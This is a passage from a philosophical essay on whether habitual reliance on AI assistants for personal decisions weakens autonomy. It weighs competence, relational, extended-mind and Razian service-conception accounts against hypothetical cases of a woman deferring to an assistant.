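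Buijsman and colleagues think lost competence is easier to detect and repair than values that have changed without a person's noticing, and that taking the system away is sometimes enough to restore it. But they expect people to detect the loss partly through introspection, and in C the woman would be relying on her weakened judgement to do that.

### Which skills belong to self-government

Few people think that calculators have made them less autonomous, so a competence theorist has to explain why mental arithmetic differs from judging what matters in one's life. One difference is how people can check the answer. A sum has the same answer whoever asks, so a person who cannot add can compare two calculators. Whether a better job is worth living far from family depends partly on what the person deciding cares about, so a second AI assistant agreeing with the first would not settle it.

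Meyers's account gives a deeper reason. She thinks people partly form their values by working out what they want. The woman may not know how much her brother matters to her until she has struggled over whether to apologise. If she skips the struggle, she may never form the attachment or resentment it would have produced, so there is no finished answer for the assistant to report. A calculator doesn't interfere with anything like this, because doing a sum by hand doesn't change the answer.

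Still, the two kinds of skill are hard to separate. A patient who cannot understand percentages cannot properly weigh a surgeon's figures for the risk of infection, so some arithmetic matters as a means to self-government. A clear explanation from someone else can often make up for not having that skill.

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes a more formal answer. It contrasts robot vacuum cleaners and pocket calculators, which seem harmless, with using a language model to choose whom to date or to write one's first academic essay. The proposal is that people should avoid losing the skills that make up individual or collective autonomy, which fall into three groups:

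- general capacities for making informed decisions over the course of a life;
- skills for reaching and maintaining democratic decisions;
- skills that AI cannot simulate in the first place, with moral cognition and value-based decision-making as examples.

The woman's case falls mainly into the group of general capacities for informed decisions, and that part of the proposal is sound. The appeal to what AI cannot simulate is weaker. Assistants already produce moral reasoning on request, and if we kept a skill only because machines lack it, that reason would disappear as they improved. A better reason for the woman to be able to judge what she owes her brother is that the relationship is hers, however well an assistant can reason about it.

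The abstract lists four arguments: unhealthy dependence, an electromagnetic pulse, the human value of autonomy, and the right to an open future. The pulse presumably stands for a sudden loss of electronics. If so, the argument is too broad, because it also applies to skills such as reading maps and doing long division. The right to an open future usually means a child's right to reach adulthood with important options still available. That right strongly supports protecting the fifteen-year-old in D but gives little support for restricting what an adult may ask.

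In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), Shannon Vallor argues that moral skills need practice. People acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly handling real situations, she argues, and technology can remove the opportunities to do so. For example, a robot that takes over looking after an elderly parent may also take away the experience through which the child would have learned to care well. The quarrel over the mother's care gives the woman an opportunity to practise. An assistant that tells her to apologise, and what to say, may bring about a good apology but leave her no better at handling the next quarrel. Vallor also thinks that technology could improve moral skills, so she is not arguing against using it in general.

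### Two objections

Critics may say that the competence view turns every lost skill into a loss of autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues invite this objection when they say that the programmer who codes less well alone has given up some autonomy. "Less self-sufficient" would be a clearer description, because if he wanted a working program and got one, he governed himself as well as before. The competence view is more convincing when it covers only the skills people use to work out what they want, judge the means and advice on offer, and act on their conclusions.

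Even this narrower view seems to favour clever and articulate people. Meyers replies that a life plan is a rough and only partly articulated idea of a life worth living, and that almost every healthy person has one. The view may also raise the worry that people whose skills decline will lose their rights. Paul Benson, also writing in Veltman and Piper's volume, distinguishes a person's capability for autonomous action from her standing as a moral and political equal. So women whose self-doubt undermines their autonomy still have full rights to take part in politics. The woman in C likewise keeps her right to decide about her knee.

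The other objection is that losing an ability is not in itself a wrong. This is correct, and competence theorists can accept it, because their view is about what autonomy is and how much of it a person has. Mill himself thought people should be free to act on their own judgement at their own risk, however poorly they had developed it.

Kant's objection to renouncing enlightenment does not fit the woman's case. He wrote that a person may postpone enlightenment for a time, but that to renounce it, even only for himself, is to violate "the sacred right of humanity". This implies that a person can violate something in herself even if nobody else wrongs her. But Kant was arguing against binding people permanently to a religious creed that nobody may publicly question. The woman has made no such commitment and could start deciding for herself tomorrow, however badly. Kant also remarks that people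 gradually work their way out of barbarism if nobody deliberately tries to keep them in it. An assistant that answers her honestly is not trying to keep her dependent, unlike the guardians Kant describes.

### What the view implies for C and D

In C, the woman can probably still recognise her feelings, remember her past and carry out a decision. But she has lost much of her ability to compare options and, above all, to judge the advice she gets. On Meyers's account, she is still autonomous, but less so than two years ago, and approving of the habit does not restore what she has lost.

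Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, treats C more leniently. For Walsh, a person can autonomously defer to someone else if she shows enough competence, and authorises the deference, when it begins "and / or" while it continues. If competence at the beginning is enough, the woman in C defers autonomously, because she could judge the assistant well when she started using it. If she must also remain competent, she does not. The stricter reading is better for an open-ended habit, since an adviser that deserved her trust two years ago may not deserve it now, and she can no longer tell. Her claim to autonomy would be stronger if she had handed over a single decision and then lived with the result.

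The woman in D was never competent, so she fails on both readings. Meyers thinks children acquire autonomy skills when adults model those skills, provide chances to use them and prompt children to use them often. An assistant that answers all her hard questions from the age of fifteen removes many of those chances, even if her parents do everything else well. Like Martin, she might be prosperous and respected at forty. But Martin felt discontent that he could have examined, whereas she might follow good advice into a life that suits her and feel none.

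The woman also has better prospects of recovery in C, where she has earlier decisions to remember and old habits of thought to revive. In D, she would be learning to decide for the first time as an adult, with a job and perhaps children depending on the outcome. The few falls that Kant expects of anyone learning to think for themselves would do her more harm than they would have at fifteen.

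## Substantive and relational views: self-trust, responsiveness to reasons and who holds power

Someone could have every skill on Meyers's list and still not govern her own life, because she might no longer believe that her judgement counts, or other people might control most of what she can do. Substantive accounts of autonomy therefore add requirements about a person's attitude to herself or her grasp of reasons. Relational accounts cover her position among other people, including those with power over her. An AI assistant raises both concerns, because its users may come to trust it more than themselves and it belongs to a company they do not control.

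### Strong and weak substantive accounts

On a strong substantive account, some choices can't be autonomous because of their content. Thomas Hill, for example, thinks the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because someone who chooses subservience fails to treat herself as a moral equal. On a weak substantive account, such as Paul Benson's, an autonomous person can choose anything but must have a certain attitude toward herself.

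Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, uses Adam and Eve to illustrate the difference between strong and weak substantive accounts. On a strong account, they might be autonomous only if they leave the fruit of a particular tree alone, which limits what they can autonomously choose. On a weak account, they could eat it autonomously, provided they can appreciate the reasons for and against doing so. Knutzen prefers to call these constraints direct and indirect, because a "weak" account can be harder to satisfy than a "strong" one.

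On a strong account, the woman's reliance on her assistant would be incompatible with autonomy only if it amounted to subservience. In A it does not, since she sometimes overrules the assistant. In C she comes closer to subservience, but she still consults it to serve her own interests. Procedural theorists also object to strong accounts on the ground that people can govern themselves badly. Knutzen finds that few philosophers hold strong accounts, and the more promising substantive accounts concern attitudes and abilities.

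### When deference damages self-trust

Benson describes an excitable woman prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician, takes this as a sign of mental instability and treats her as if she were crazy. She trusts him, and the medical establishment agrees with him, so she seems to have good reasons to believe it. She can still reason well, but she becomes disoriented and loses her sense of her own worth. Benson thinks she has lost autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that autonomy requires a person to regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct, by standards she thinks others could appropriately apply to it.

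Someone who habitually takes advice can meet this requirement. Suppose the woman apologises to her brother on the assistant's advice, and he asks her why. In A, she might say that she had been unfair about their mother's care and that the assistant helped her see it. In C, she might say that she is a poor judge of family quarrels, so she asked the assistant, and that she stands by the apology. Either answer would meet Benson's requirement, because she treats the apology as hers to defend. She would fail it if she thought her brother should ask the assistant instead, or that her own view of the quarrel was not worth having.

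The damage is a change in how she sees her own standing. She can sensibly believe that the assistant knows more about knees than she does without concluding that what she thinks about her life doesn't matter. Benson's physician produces that second kind of belief in his wife by demeaning her. An honest assistant would not demean its user, but it might have a similar effect simply by being right more often than she is.

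Trudy Govier argues that losing self-trust undermines autonomy by undermining critical reflection, which requires people to rely on their own judgement and to be able to keep relying on it when others criticise them. She draws on the experiences of victims of rape and incest, who tended to blame themselves and doubt their competence afterwards. Carolyn McLeod adds that autonomy requires justified self-trust, which a person who overestimates her competence lacks.

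McLeod and Benson therefore treat C differently. The woman fails McLeod's condition of justified self-trust because she either trusts her judgement about the job without justification or distrusts it. Benson's condition depends on how she regards herself, so a woman who has lost the ability to judge advice but cheerfully answers for what she does would meet it. This is a weakness in Benson's account as a test for AI reliance, because a fluent assistant could leave a user feeling capable of answering for decisions that she doesn't understand.

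### Recognising and applying reasons

Normative competence fills this gap. It is the ability to recognise the standards that apply to a choice and use them in making it. Susan Wolf gives the example of JoJo, whose father, a sadistic tyrant, raised him to share his values. JoJo does what he wants and fully approves of it. Wolf argues that he is neither free nor responsible, because his upbringing destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong.

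On Wolf's account, the woman in C would lose autonomy only if she could no longer see moral reasons, for example that her brother deserves an apology if she treated him unfairly. Being unable to judge whether to try physiotherapy would not affect her autonomy. Benson's early work covers more of her case, because its test is whether a person can identify and apply the norms of a particular domain, such as work, family or friendship. By that test, she could be competent in family matters but not in her career.

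But Benson took these norms from the people and institutions around a person, which creates a problem. If everyone the woman knows settles hard questions by asking an assistant, asking one is the accepted standard, and she meets it perfectly. Feminist critics raise the same problem about women who skilfully apply the oppressive standards of their communities. Benson later revised the account for a different reason. It seemed to conflate autonomy with moral responsibility.

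Natalie Stoljar sets a stricter standard. She holds that normative competence requires true beliefs as well as critical reflection, as Lee (2022) reports in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*. Stoljar discusses Kristin Luker's study of women who had access to contraception and knew how to use it, but who risked pregnancy and later had abortions. Luker thought the women had rationally weighed costs and benefits. But some of their reasons came from norms, such as the idea that it is unseemly for a woman to plan for sex or that childbearing makes her more worthy. Stoljar argues that the women met every procedural test but were not autonomous, because they had absorbed a false norm so thoroughly that they could not perceive it as false.

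Elizabeth Sperry objects that Stoljar assumes too much about what the women believed. In the 1960s, a woman who needed to marry might have to prove her fertility to men who cared about it, whether or not she agreed with them. Another interviewee stopped using contraception because the responsibility spoiled her enjoyment of sex. Sperry's objection applies equally to AI. A record of someone following every recommendation for two years would not show whether she had lost her grasp of reasons or had sensibly concluded that the advice was better than her own judgment.

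On this kind of account, the woman's deference counts as a loss only if it weakens her ability to tell what counts as a reason and how heavily. If she forgets to consider that moving to another city would leave her mother with less help, that is a lapse that a reminder would fix. If someone reminds her and she still cannot tell whether it should count against the job, or how heavily, she has lost something more important. The woman in C is in or near that position.

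Knutzen offers two arguments for including such abilities in autonomy. The first is that procedural theorists often require accurate information about facts but not about values, which he considers arbitrary. Christman's account disqualifies the woman who wrongly thinks doctors check every answer, but less clearly disqualifies one who wrongly thinks her own preferences are worthless. The second argument is that a person can be fully responsible for a choice only if she can track what makes it good or bad. Both arguments support treating C as a real loss, whatever the woman thinks of her habit.

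Lee objects that autonomy cannot depend on normative competence alone. Her example, from Meyers, is a "macho male" who beats his wife and respects himself for it, because he has absorbed the sexist conventions around him. He cannot see that these norms are false, so on Stoljar's account he is no more autonomous than the women in Luker's study. Lee finds this implausible, because society lets him do much as he pleases and he could give up his norms without losing much, while a woman who gave up hers might lose her chance of marriage.

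A similar contrast could arise at an AI company, where an executive might accept whatever the company's own assistant recommends, including its recommendations on how it should advise customers. He judges advice as badly as the woman in C, but unlike her, he can change the product. Lee's objection shows that two people with the same loss of judgement can differ greatly in how much control they have over their lives, and relational accounts try to explain that difference. The objection does not show that the loss is unimportant in either person.

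### A company that can change, price or withdraw the adviser

Govier's account is relational in the causal sense, since how others treat a person affects her self-trust, which in turn affects her reflection. Constitutive accounts go further and treat a person's social environment or standing as part of her autonomy, as Baumann notes in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (2008). On these accounts, two people with identical minds could differ in autonomy.

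Marina Oshana's account is constitutive because it requires actual power over the direction of one's life. She thinks a medieval serf lacked autonomy, whether or not he was content, because the lord controlled his ordinary affairs. Conversely, a competent prisoner becomes autonomous on release into suitable conditions, even if he would prefer to go back. For Oshana, then, approving of one's situation doesn't determine whether one is autonomous, and the woman's contentment with her assistant in A and C is no evidence that she governs her own life.

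The company that runs the assistant has at least three kinds of power over her. It can change the model so that the advice becomes more cautious about changing jobs or more favourable to a particular clinic, it can raise the price, and it can withdraw the service or close her account. In A, she would probably notice a change in the advice, and she could manage without the assistant. In C, she would not notice the change, and losing the assistant would leave her without a way of making major decisions.

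This is less power than others hold over the woman in Oshana's example, who lives under the Taliban, cannot travel without a male relative's permission and faces harsh punishment for any show of independence. No AI company can forbid the woman in C to take a job. But Oshana also says that her Taliban Woman's plan of life stays in force only because of someone else's will. Similarly, the woman in C can run her life as she does only as long as the company chooses to support her way of doing so, even if the company never abuses its position.

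People depend on many companies without losing autonomy. An electricity supplier can also raise the woman's prices or cut her off, but it can't change what she concludes about her brother. Competition would give her some protection from the assistant company's power, since she could switch to a rival if the price rose or the service closed. It would protect her much less from an unannounced change in the advice, because in C she can't tell which company's assistant is better. Her inability to judge advice therefore increases the company's power over her, even if the company did nothing to cause that inability.

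Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, make a related point about assistants that act for their users. By answering messages and making reservations, such an assistant helps shape the circumstances in which its user lives and acts. Unlike a human assistant, it has no position of its own in those circumstances, but the company behind it does, and the company's interests may differ from the user's. A description of the relationship that mentions only the user and the assistant therefore omits the company, which holds the power.

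### Answering to other people

Andrea Westlund defends a relational account on which autonomy does not require decent social conditions. For her, an autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable for the commitments she acts on when other people challenge them. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is prepared to consider and respond to criticisms, even if they never persuade her, and the other is not. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. In a reply to critics, she describes this disposition as a normative competence and says the autonomous person sees herself as always a possible partner in deliberation.

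Suppose the woman's friend doubts that she should move for the job. In A, she can explain why the reasons persuade her, and she might change her mind. In C, she might copy her friend's objection into the assistant and send back its reply. The reply might be excellent, but it would not be her own answer. Westlund similarly says that excessively deferential people, if they answer for themselves at all, give the reasons of those they defer to. The woman in C does better if she can defend her deference, for example by explaining why she trusts the assistant and listening when her friend questions that trust.

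Stoljar argues in *Answerability* that this disposition may be enough for moral responsibility but is not enough for autonomy. C supports her view. The woman could defend her trust in the assistant sincerely and with an open mind, and so be responsible for relying on it, while knowing too little to recognise a good objection. Westlund's test is better at detecting people who have stopped listening to anyone but their assistant.

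Catriona Mackenzie suggests that these accounts describe different parts of autonomy. Her three dimensions are self-determination (having the opportunities to make and carry out important decisions), self-governance (having the skills to do so) and self-authorisation (regarding oneself as entitled to do so). They separate problems that might otherwise look alike:

- If the company closes the woman's account and no other adviser is available, she loses some self-determination.
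- If she can no longer compare two job offers, she loses self-governance.
- If she comes to think that she has no business deciding, she loses self-authorisation.

Each problem calls for a different remedy. Encouraging the woman to believe in herself would not lower the price of the service, and a cheaper service would not restore her judgement. But the scheme doesn't settle how much each dimension matters, or whether a person can be autonomous if she lacks one of them.

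### Does this license paternalism?

In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) argues that accounts like Oshana's harm the people they are meant to help. Like the procedural theorists, she uses the concept of autonomy to limit paternalism. If autonomy includes decent social conditions, oppressed people have less of it by definition, however clearly they think.

Khader draws three consequences. First, privileged people would have a stronger claim than oppressed people to run their own lives. Second, we could no longer object that coercing someone violates her autonomy, and coercion could even seem to increase her autonomy by giving her better options. Third, policymakers who take away something people care about might overlook the loss, since they could count new opportunities as compensation. Oshana accepts part of this, writing that strong paternalistic intervention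 is sometimes needed to preserve a competent person's autonomy when her own conduct threatens it.

In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, an essay for general readers, Khader gives the example of a teenage girl who accepts an early marriage. There are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage offers some security. A policymaker who assumes she isn't autonomous has little reason to ask why she agreed. He may prevent the marriage and leave her with neither a husband's income nor a job.

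The same could happen to people who rely on AI. Someone who can't afford a lawyer or a therapist may take every serious question to a free chatbot, while a richer person pays several human advisers. On Oshana's account, the poorer person is probably less autonomous. A regulator could cite this to restrict her use of the chatbot for the sake of her autonomy, which would leave her with no adviser.

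Relational theorists have several replies. Stoljar says that autonomy requires the freedom to do otherwise, which calls for giving people options but not forcing them to use them. Mackenzie says that people are entitled to freedom from coercion because they are rational, whether or not they are fully autonomous. Khader considers both replies ad hoc. She argues that theorists already have the concept of opportunity and need to explain what they gain by calling it autonomy.

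Knutzen has a better reply, though he offers it in defence of accounts based on the ability to recognise reasons. He argues that people have the right to decide for themselves once their ability reaches a threshold, which can be low, and that differences above it need not change anyone's rights. This reply is harder for Oshana to use, because a threshold of social power would exclude the people Khader wants to protect. Khader exempts Westlund's account from the objection, since people can be disposed to answer for themselves without good social conditions.

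Khader's objection is convincing against restrictions on users, but less so against restrictions on companies. A rule requiring an AI company to give notice before withdrawing an assistant, or to let users take their records to a competitor, need not override anything the woman wants. The company's great power over people who cannot easily do without it is enough to justify such a rule, so the case for it does not depend on calling her non-autonomous.

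### Ferdman on environments that are hostile to capacities

Oshana's account is about who has power over a person. In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, published in *AI & Society*, Ferdman (2025) instead examines what a person's surroundings encourage her to do. Ferdman argues that these surroundings can prevent people from developing important abilities even when no single use of AI is wrong. Her concern is flourishing, of which autonomy is at most a part, but her argument also explains how people could gradually lose deliberative competence without anyone choosing it.

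Ferdman distinguishes skills from core capacities. Skills, in her sense, are kinds of expertise such as basket-weaving, coding or navigating, and people have always given some up as technology changed. Core capacities include the abilities to reason and know, to care for others and act morally, to create, and to exert one's will. She calls the will a "meta-capacity" because developing the others takes effort. Losing a skill may be harmless, but Ferdman thinks the decline of a core capacity is always a cause for worry.

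Core capacities and particular skills are less separate than this suggests, since people exercise the capacities by using the skills. A programmer who stops writing code also stops practising a demanding kind of reasoning. Ferdman partly allows for this by stressing cumulative effects. A washing machine removes little besides drudgery, but automating writing, planning, navigation and decision-making all at once may leave people with few occasions to practise anything difficult.

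Ferdman's explanation begins with the idea that people need long practice, including failures, and the help of others to acquire capacities. A good mentor passes on the technique and a sense that the ability is worth having. Surroundings also matter because they invite some activities more than others, as a library invites reading. Ferdman calls an environment capacity-hostile if it offers few invitations to develop and use core capacities. The problem becomes serious when the shortage lasts and discourages people from making up for it elsewhere.

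An assistant that plans people's lives could help create such an environment. Ferdman imagines a user who asks for a plan to find a partner, choose a career or resolve a conflict with a friend. The assistant proposes a plan and adjusts it to the user's preferences, and the user carries it out. Planning normally involves settling on one option and coordinating it with one's other aims, and here the assistant does both. The user comes to follow plans instead of forming them. A good mentor steps back as the pupil improves, but the assistant is always available for the next decision.

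Ferdman compares following such a plan to a habit, because the user responds to something in her environment instead of starting the activity herself. This is not quite right, since in Ferdman's own example the user starts the process by asking. But the user still gives up the work between asking and acting, which is enough for the argument.

The structural part of the argument is most persuasive for D. A fifteen-year-old girl whose friends, parents and teachers all take their hard questions to an assistant has few people to show her how to decide, or to convince her that it is worth learning. Telling her to use more self-control would not address this, and Ferdman says people should not have to be "virtuous superheroes", a phrase she takes from Mitcham. The woman in C has already learned to decide, so her surroundings explain only why she stopped practising. Ferdman is also cautious about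 how often any of this happens. She calls some of the evidence tentative, and says an assistant would not be hostile to capacities if the time it saved went into activities that exercised them.

Nobody need have wronged the user in any particular exchange, but Ferdman thinks people are morally obliged to provide one another with surroundings in which everyone can develop core capacities. In the summary of a talk, Ferdman calls for a political morality that regulates against capacity-hostile AI environments. On this view, the woman in D would have a complaint against her society as much as against the company.

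### Is one view of the good life built in?

Ferdman openly bases her argument on perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in developing and exercising certain human capacities. Other relational accounts face the complaint that they rely on perfectionism without saying so. Christman argues that Oshana builds an ideal of equality into autonomy, so that only an egalitarian political arrangement could be compatible with it. As Stoljar explains, Joseph Raz explicitly links autonomy to perfectionism, treating autonomy as a moral ideal that requires adequate options, which he thinks the state should supply.

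One of Ferdman's strongest claims depends on perfectionism. She holds that following an assistant's plan is worse than forming one's own, even if the plan is good and fully fits the person's values. Someone who cares about composing music and finds planning tedious could reasonably disagree. Ferdman would allow him to hand over his planning if composing kept his capacities in use, but she would still judge his life by a standard he might not share.

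Much of Ferdman's argument does not depend on that standard. Readers who reject perfectionism can still accept that surroundings affect how much people practise deciding, and then ask how losing that practice affects the abilities that self-government requires. Read this way, Ferdman offers a cause for the decline that competence theorists describe. Oshana cannot avoid the complaint as easily, because she makes social conditions part of autonomy itself.

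### How the accounts divide over A and C

The disagreement about A is over whether circumstances alone can reduce autonomy. Suppose the woman in A lives in a town where her employer, clinic and bank deal with the public only through one company's assistant. She still judges its advice well, respects herself and answers for what she does. Benson, Wolf and Westlund would find no loss of autonomy. Oshana would find a loss if the company controlled enough of what matters in her life, and Mackenzie would say that she had lost only self-determination. Khader would say that she has fewer opportunities and should complain about that directly. Khader's description is better here because it identifies what is wrong without casting doubt on the woman's competence to run her life.

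C divides them differently. If a public body took over the assistant, fixed the price and guaranteed the service for life, Oshana would have less to object to, although she also requires rational competence, which the woman may lack. For Benson and Westlund, the woman's autonomy would still depend on how she regards herself and whether she responds to challenges. For Stoljar and Knutzen, the main problem would remain, because she still could not tell good reasons from bad ones. They have the stronger case, since a secure service and self-confidence, though worth having, would not enable her to judge whether to have the operation.

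The two kinds of problem also interact. If the company had to announce every significant change to its model, the woman in A could consider what the change meant for her and decide whether to stay, but in C she would probably ask the assistant instead.

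## Whether judgement exercised with an assistant is still one's own

Competence theorists judge the woman in C by what she can do without the assistant. If they judged her by what she and the assistant decide together, they might find she deliberates better than she did two years ago. Whether she has lost anything then depends on whether the assistant's contribution counts as hers. Those who think it is hers can point out that people have always thought with the help of things outside their heads.

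### The assistant as part of the mind

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers give the best-known argument for counting such help as one's own thinking. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often rotate a shape on screen to find out whether it will fit. By one estimate, choosing and pressing the button to rotate a shape 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds, while rotating it in imagination takes about 1,000. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

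Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition, looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They point to four features of the case. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily access the information, he accepts it automatically, and he consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last feature is necessary.

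One could object that Otto might lose the notebook, so his real mind must be whatever he can always carry with him. Clark and Chalmers reply that what matters is a reliable connection. The brain also loses abilities temporarily during sleep or drunkenness, and nobody concludes that they were never part of the mind.

The woman always has her phone with her, and the assistant answers in seconds. She accepts its answers automatically in C but examines them in A. The case for counting the assistant as part of her mind is therefore stronger in C than in A, and it gets stronger the less she examines the answers. This is awkward for anyone who defends C this way, because her lack of scrutiny is what worried the competence theorists.

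The assistant also lacks the notebook's fourth feature. Otto's notebook contains only what he put there, but the woman had no view about physiotherapy until the assistant recommended it. Clark and Chalmers allow that other people can hold part of someone's mind. A waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might store the customer's beliefs about them and perhaps his desires. But the waiter remembers what the customer already likes, while an assistant that decides whether the woman's brother deserves an apology is forming a judgement she never made. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) gives an account that fits her case better than the notebook does. It places work with generative AI between creation that a person directs from within and the extension of her thinking through outside tools.

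In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark writes that building thinking systems out of biological and non-biological parts is basic human nature. That is a good answer to the objection that thinking with a machine is unnatural, but it doesn't show that a person governs herself through every such system. Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowns a craving that is inside his own head. So even if the assistant were part of the woman's mind, that could help her meet the competence condition but wouldn't settle whether her judgement is authentic. It would also mean that a company that retrained the assistant had altered her mind.

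### Doctors, lawyers and other better judges

Ordinary reliance on experts offers a simpler defence. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, observes that people trust doctors, lawyers and auditors, often without understanding any of their reasons. Few would say that a patient loses autonomy by taking antibiotics on a doctor's word. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, asks which of a deferring person's actions is supposed to lack autonomy. The person can freely choose to defer, and is then free to act on the answer or not. Everyone depends on outside factors, so if such dependence destroyed autonomy, nobody would be autonomous.

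Howell is right about any single request. But he considers actions one at a time, and the competence theorists object to the decline of an ability over hundreds of actions.

Experts also differ from a general assistant in that they advise only within their field. A surgeon advises the woman about her knee, not her brother, and should explain the risks and let her decide whether less pain is worth six weeks on crutches. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), some people base epistemic authority, the standing of a source whose word deserves belief, on accreditation, while others also recognise lived experience. An assistant has neither when it advises on a family quarrel. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites Hauswald's argument that an assistant may still be an authority in a functional sense, because users know less than it does, cannot see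 how it reaches its answers and defer to it, as they do with human experts. This argument is plausible for diagnosis, where a later test can show who was right, but much less plausible for the quarrel.

### Raz's condition, applied to an adviser that outperforms its user

Political philosophers have a more exact account of when to set one's own judgement aside. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, examines Robert Wolff's claim that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, together with Joseph Raz's reply. Raz defends what he calls the service conception, on which authorities are justified by helping people do what they already have reason to do. In outline, it has three conditions:

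- The normal justification thesis: a person would conform better to the reasons that apply to her anyway if she intended to be guided by the authority than if she did not.
- The independence condition: the matter is one on which it is better to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself.
- The knowability condition: she is able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate.

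*The Service Conception* sets out the first two conditions, and Placani states and criticises the third in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. When the conditions hold, the authority's directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than being one more reason for her to weigh.

Raz's *The Problem of Authority* is about subjecting one's will to another's. An assistant has no right to be obeyed, but Raz's reasoning also applies to advice. Lange gives a version for belief, the "track-record" argument, which he traces to Raz and Linda Zagzebski. According to this argument, if an adviser reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own view will generally make your answers worse.

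Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant picks the better of two treatments 90 per cent of the time and the woman 70 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If she always follows the assistant, she chooses well 90 per cent of the time. If she follows her own judgement whenever they disagree, she falls to 70, and if she tosses a coin over each disagreement, she gets 80. But if she could tell which disagreements the assistant had got wrong, she would reach 97, failing only when both were wrong. The woman in A has some of this skill, but in C she has none, so she can do no better than 90. Even with an adviser that outperforms her, she may therefore lose something by no longer being able to judge its advice. This is consistent with an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, cited in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, in which people who followed AI recommendations without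 scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

The normal justification thesis has a further weakness here, because it compares the adviser with the user as she is now. If the woman is right 70 per cent of the time, an assistant that is right 65 per cent of the time fails the test. If heavy use brings her down to 60, the same assistant passes without having improved. Relying on the assistant can thus help to justify relying on it. This is harmless if the skill no longer matters, but it means that passing the test in C cannot show that she lost nothing in reaching that point.

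Knowability is also a problem in C. Lange argues that AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, that reveal when human experts are failing. This claim is too strong for current assistants, which explain their answers and often express uncertainty. But these explanations may not help, because *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that displayed reasoning encourages people to see a system as superior and defer to it. Buijsman and colleagues add that AI systems become less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, usually without warning. The woman could rely on published tests of the assistant's medical advice, but it is hard to imagine what a test of its advice about her brother would measure.

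Lange's own proposal is that people should treat AI output as one reason among others. In practice he still recommends deferring to a proven system by default. A user should hold back or reconsider if:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable adviser disagrees;
- she has a reason that the system has plausibly not considered.

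The woman in A can apply this policy. She may realise that the assistant doesn't know how much her mother depends on her. In C she could still discover a disagreement by asking a second assistant, but she would struggle to notice that a consideration was missing. Lange's policy avoids Raz's falling standard only for people who have kept enough judgement to use it.

### Advice about facts, about means and about what to value

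In his independence condition, Raz accepts that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding well. Someone could have good reason to turn down a perfect matchmaker, for example, even if the matchmaker would choose a better spouse than they would. The condition doesn't specify which decisions are like this.

Howell imagines an app, Google Morals, that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. Depending on Google Maps seems perfectly reasonable to him, but depending on Google Morals does not, even if everyone knows it is reliable. He thinks some kinds of moral deference are worse than others, and the quarrel over the mother's care can illustrate them. He finds deference on facts unproblematic, and an example would be the woman asking whether moving would harm her mother's health. He finds deference in applying one's own values somewhat troubling. The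 woman would defer in this way if she asked what to do given that she wants to be honest with her brother and also to spare her mother a scene. The assistant would then apply values she already has, as a priest might for a parishioner who shares his. Howell finds deference about basic values the worst, and an example would be the woman asking whether she owes her brother anything at all and adopting the answer as a new value.

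*A plea for moral deference* records that other philosophers have called moral deference "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". One defence of moral deference is that refusing to listen to a better judge can be reckless, since the mistake may harm other people. If the woman tends to be unfair to her brother, he has an interest in her taking good advice. This is a strong reason to defer in a particular case, but it doesn't make the resulting view hers.

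Howell considers whether people who defer on moral questions lack understanding. Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities, such as explaining in one's own words why something is wrong and working out what follows in similar cases. Howell tests this explanation with two characters. Ursula can't explain her moral views, but she reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it. Urkel can explain and apply any moral theory, but he has no moral intuitions, so he gets his basic judgements from an app. Urkel understands more, but Howell thinks he lacks something Ursula has. Howell thinks the problem lies in character, because beliefs that a person holds only by deference are largely cut off from her virtues and feelings.

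Howell doesn't regard this as a loss of autonomy. Autonomy is usually divided into competence and authenticity, though, and Urkel seems to have ample competence but values that are not yet his own. He could make them his own in time by living with them and finding that he cares about them. Conversely, someone who reasons badly aloud, like Ursula, may still be acting on values that are thoroughly her own.

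### Following a route and ending a marriage

A man follows satellite navigation to a hospital in an unfamiliar town. That night he asks an assistant whether to end his marriage, and he does what it recommends. Most people would find only the second kind of reliance disturbing. The two cases differ in how much he can count on having the help, whether he can check it, and whether his question is about means or ends, so it is useful to vary these one at a time.

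Whether help is always available affects how much he risks by relying on it, but doesn't determine whose decision it is. If the navigation fails, he is late, and if the assistant fails, he may be unable to decide. If neither service could ever fail, his inability to read a map would no longer matter much, as Clark and Chalmers's point about reliable connections would suggest. His reliance on the assistant in deciding about the marriage would still be as troubling as before, because the worry was never mainly that the assistant might be offline.

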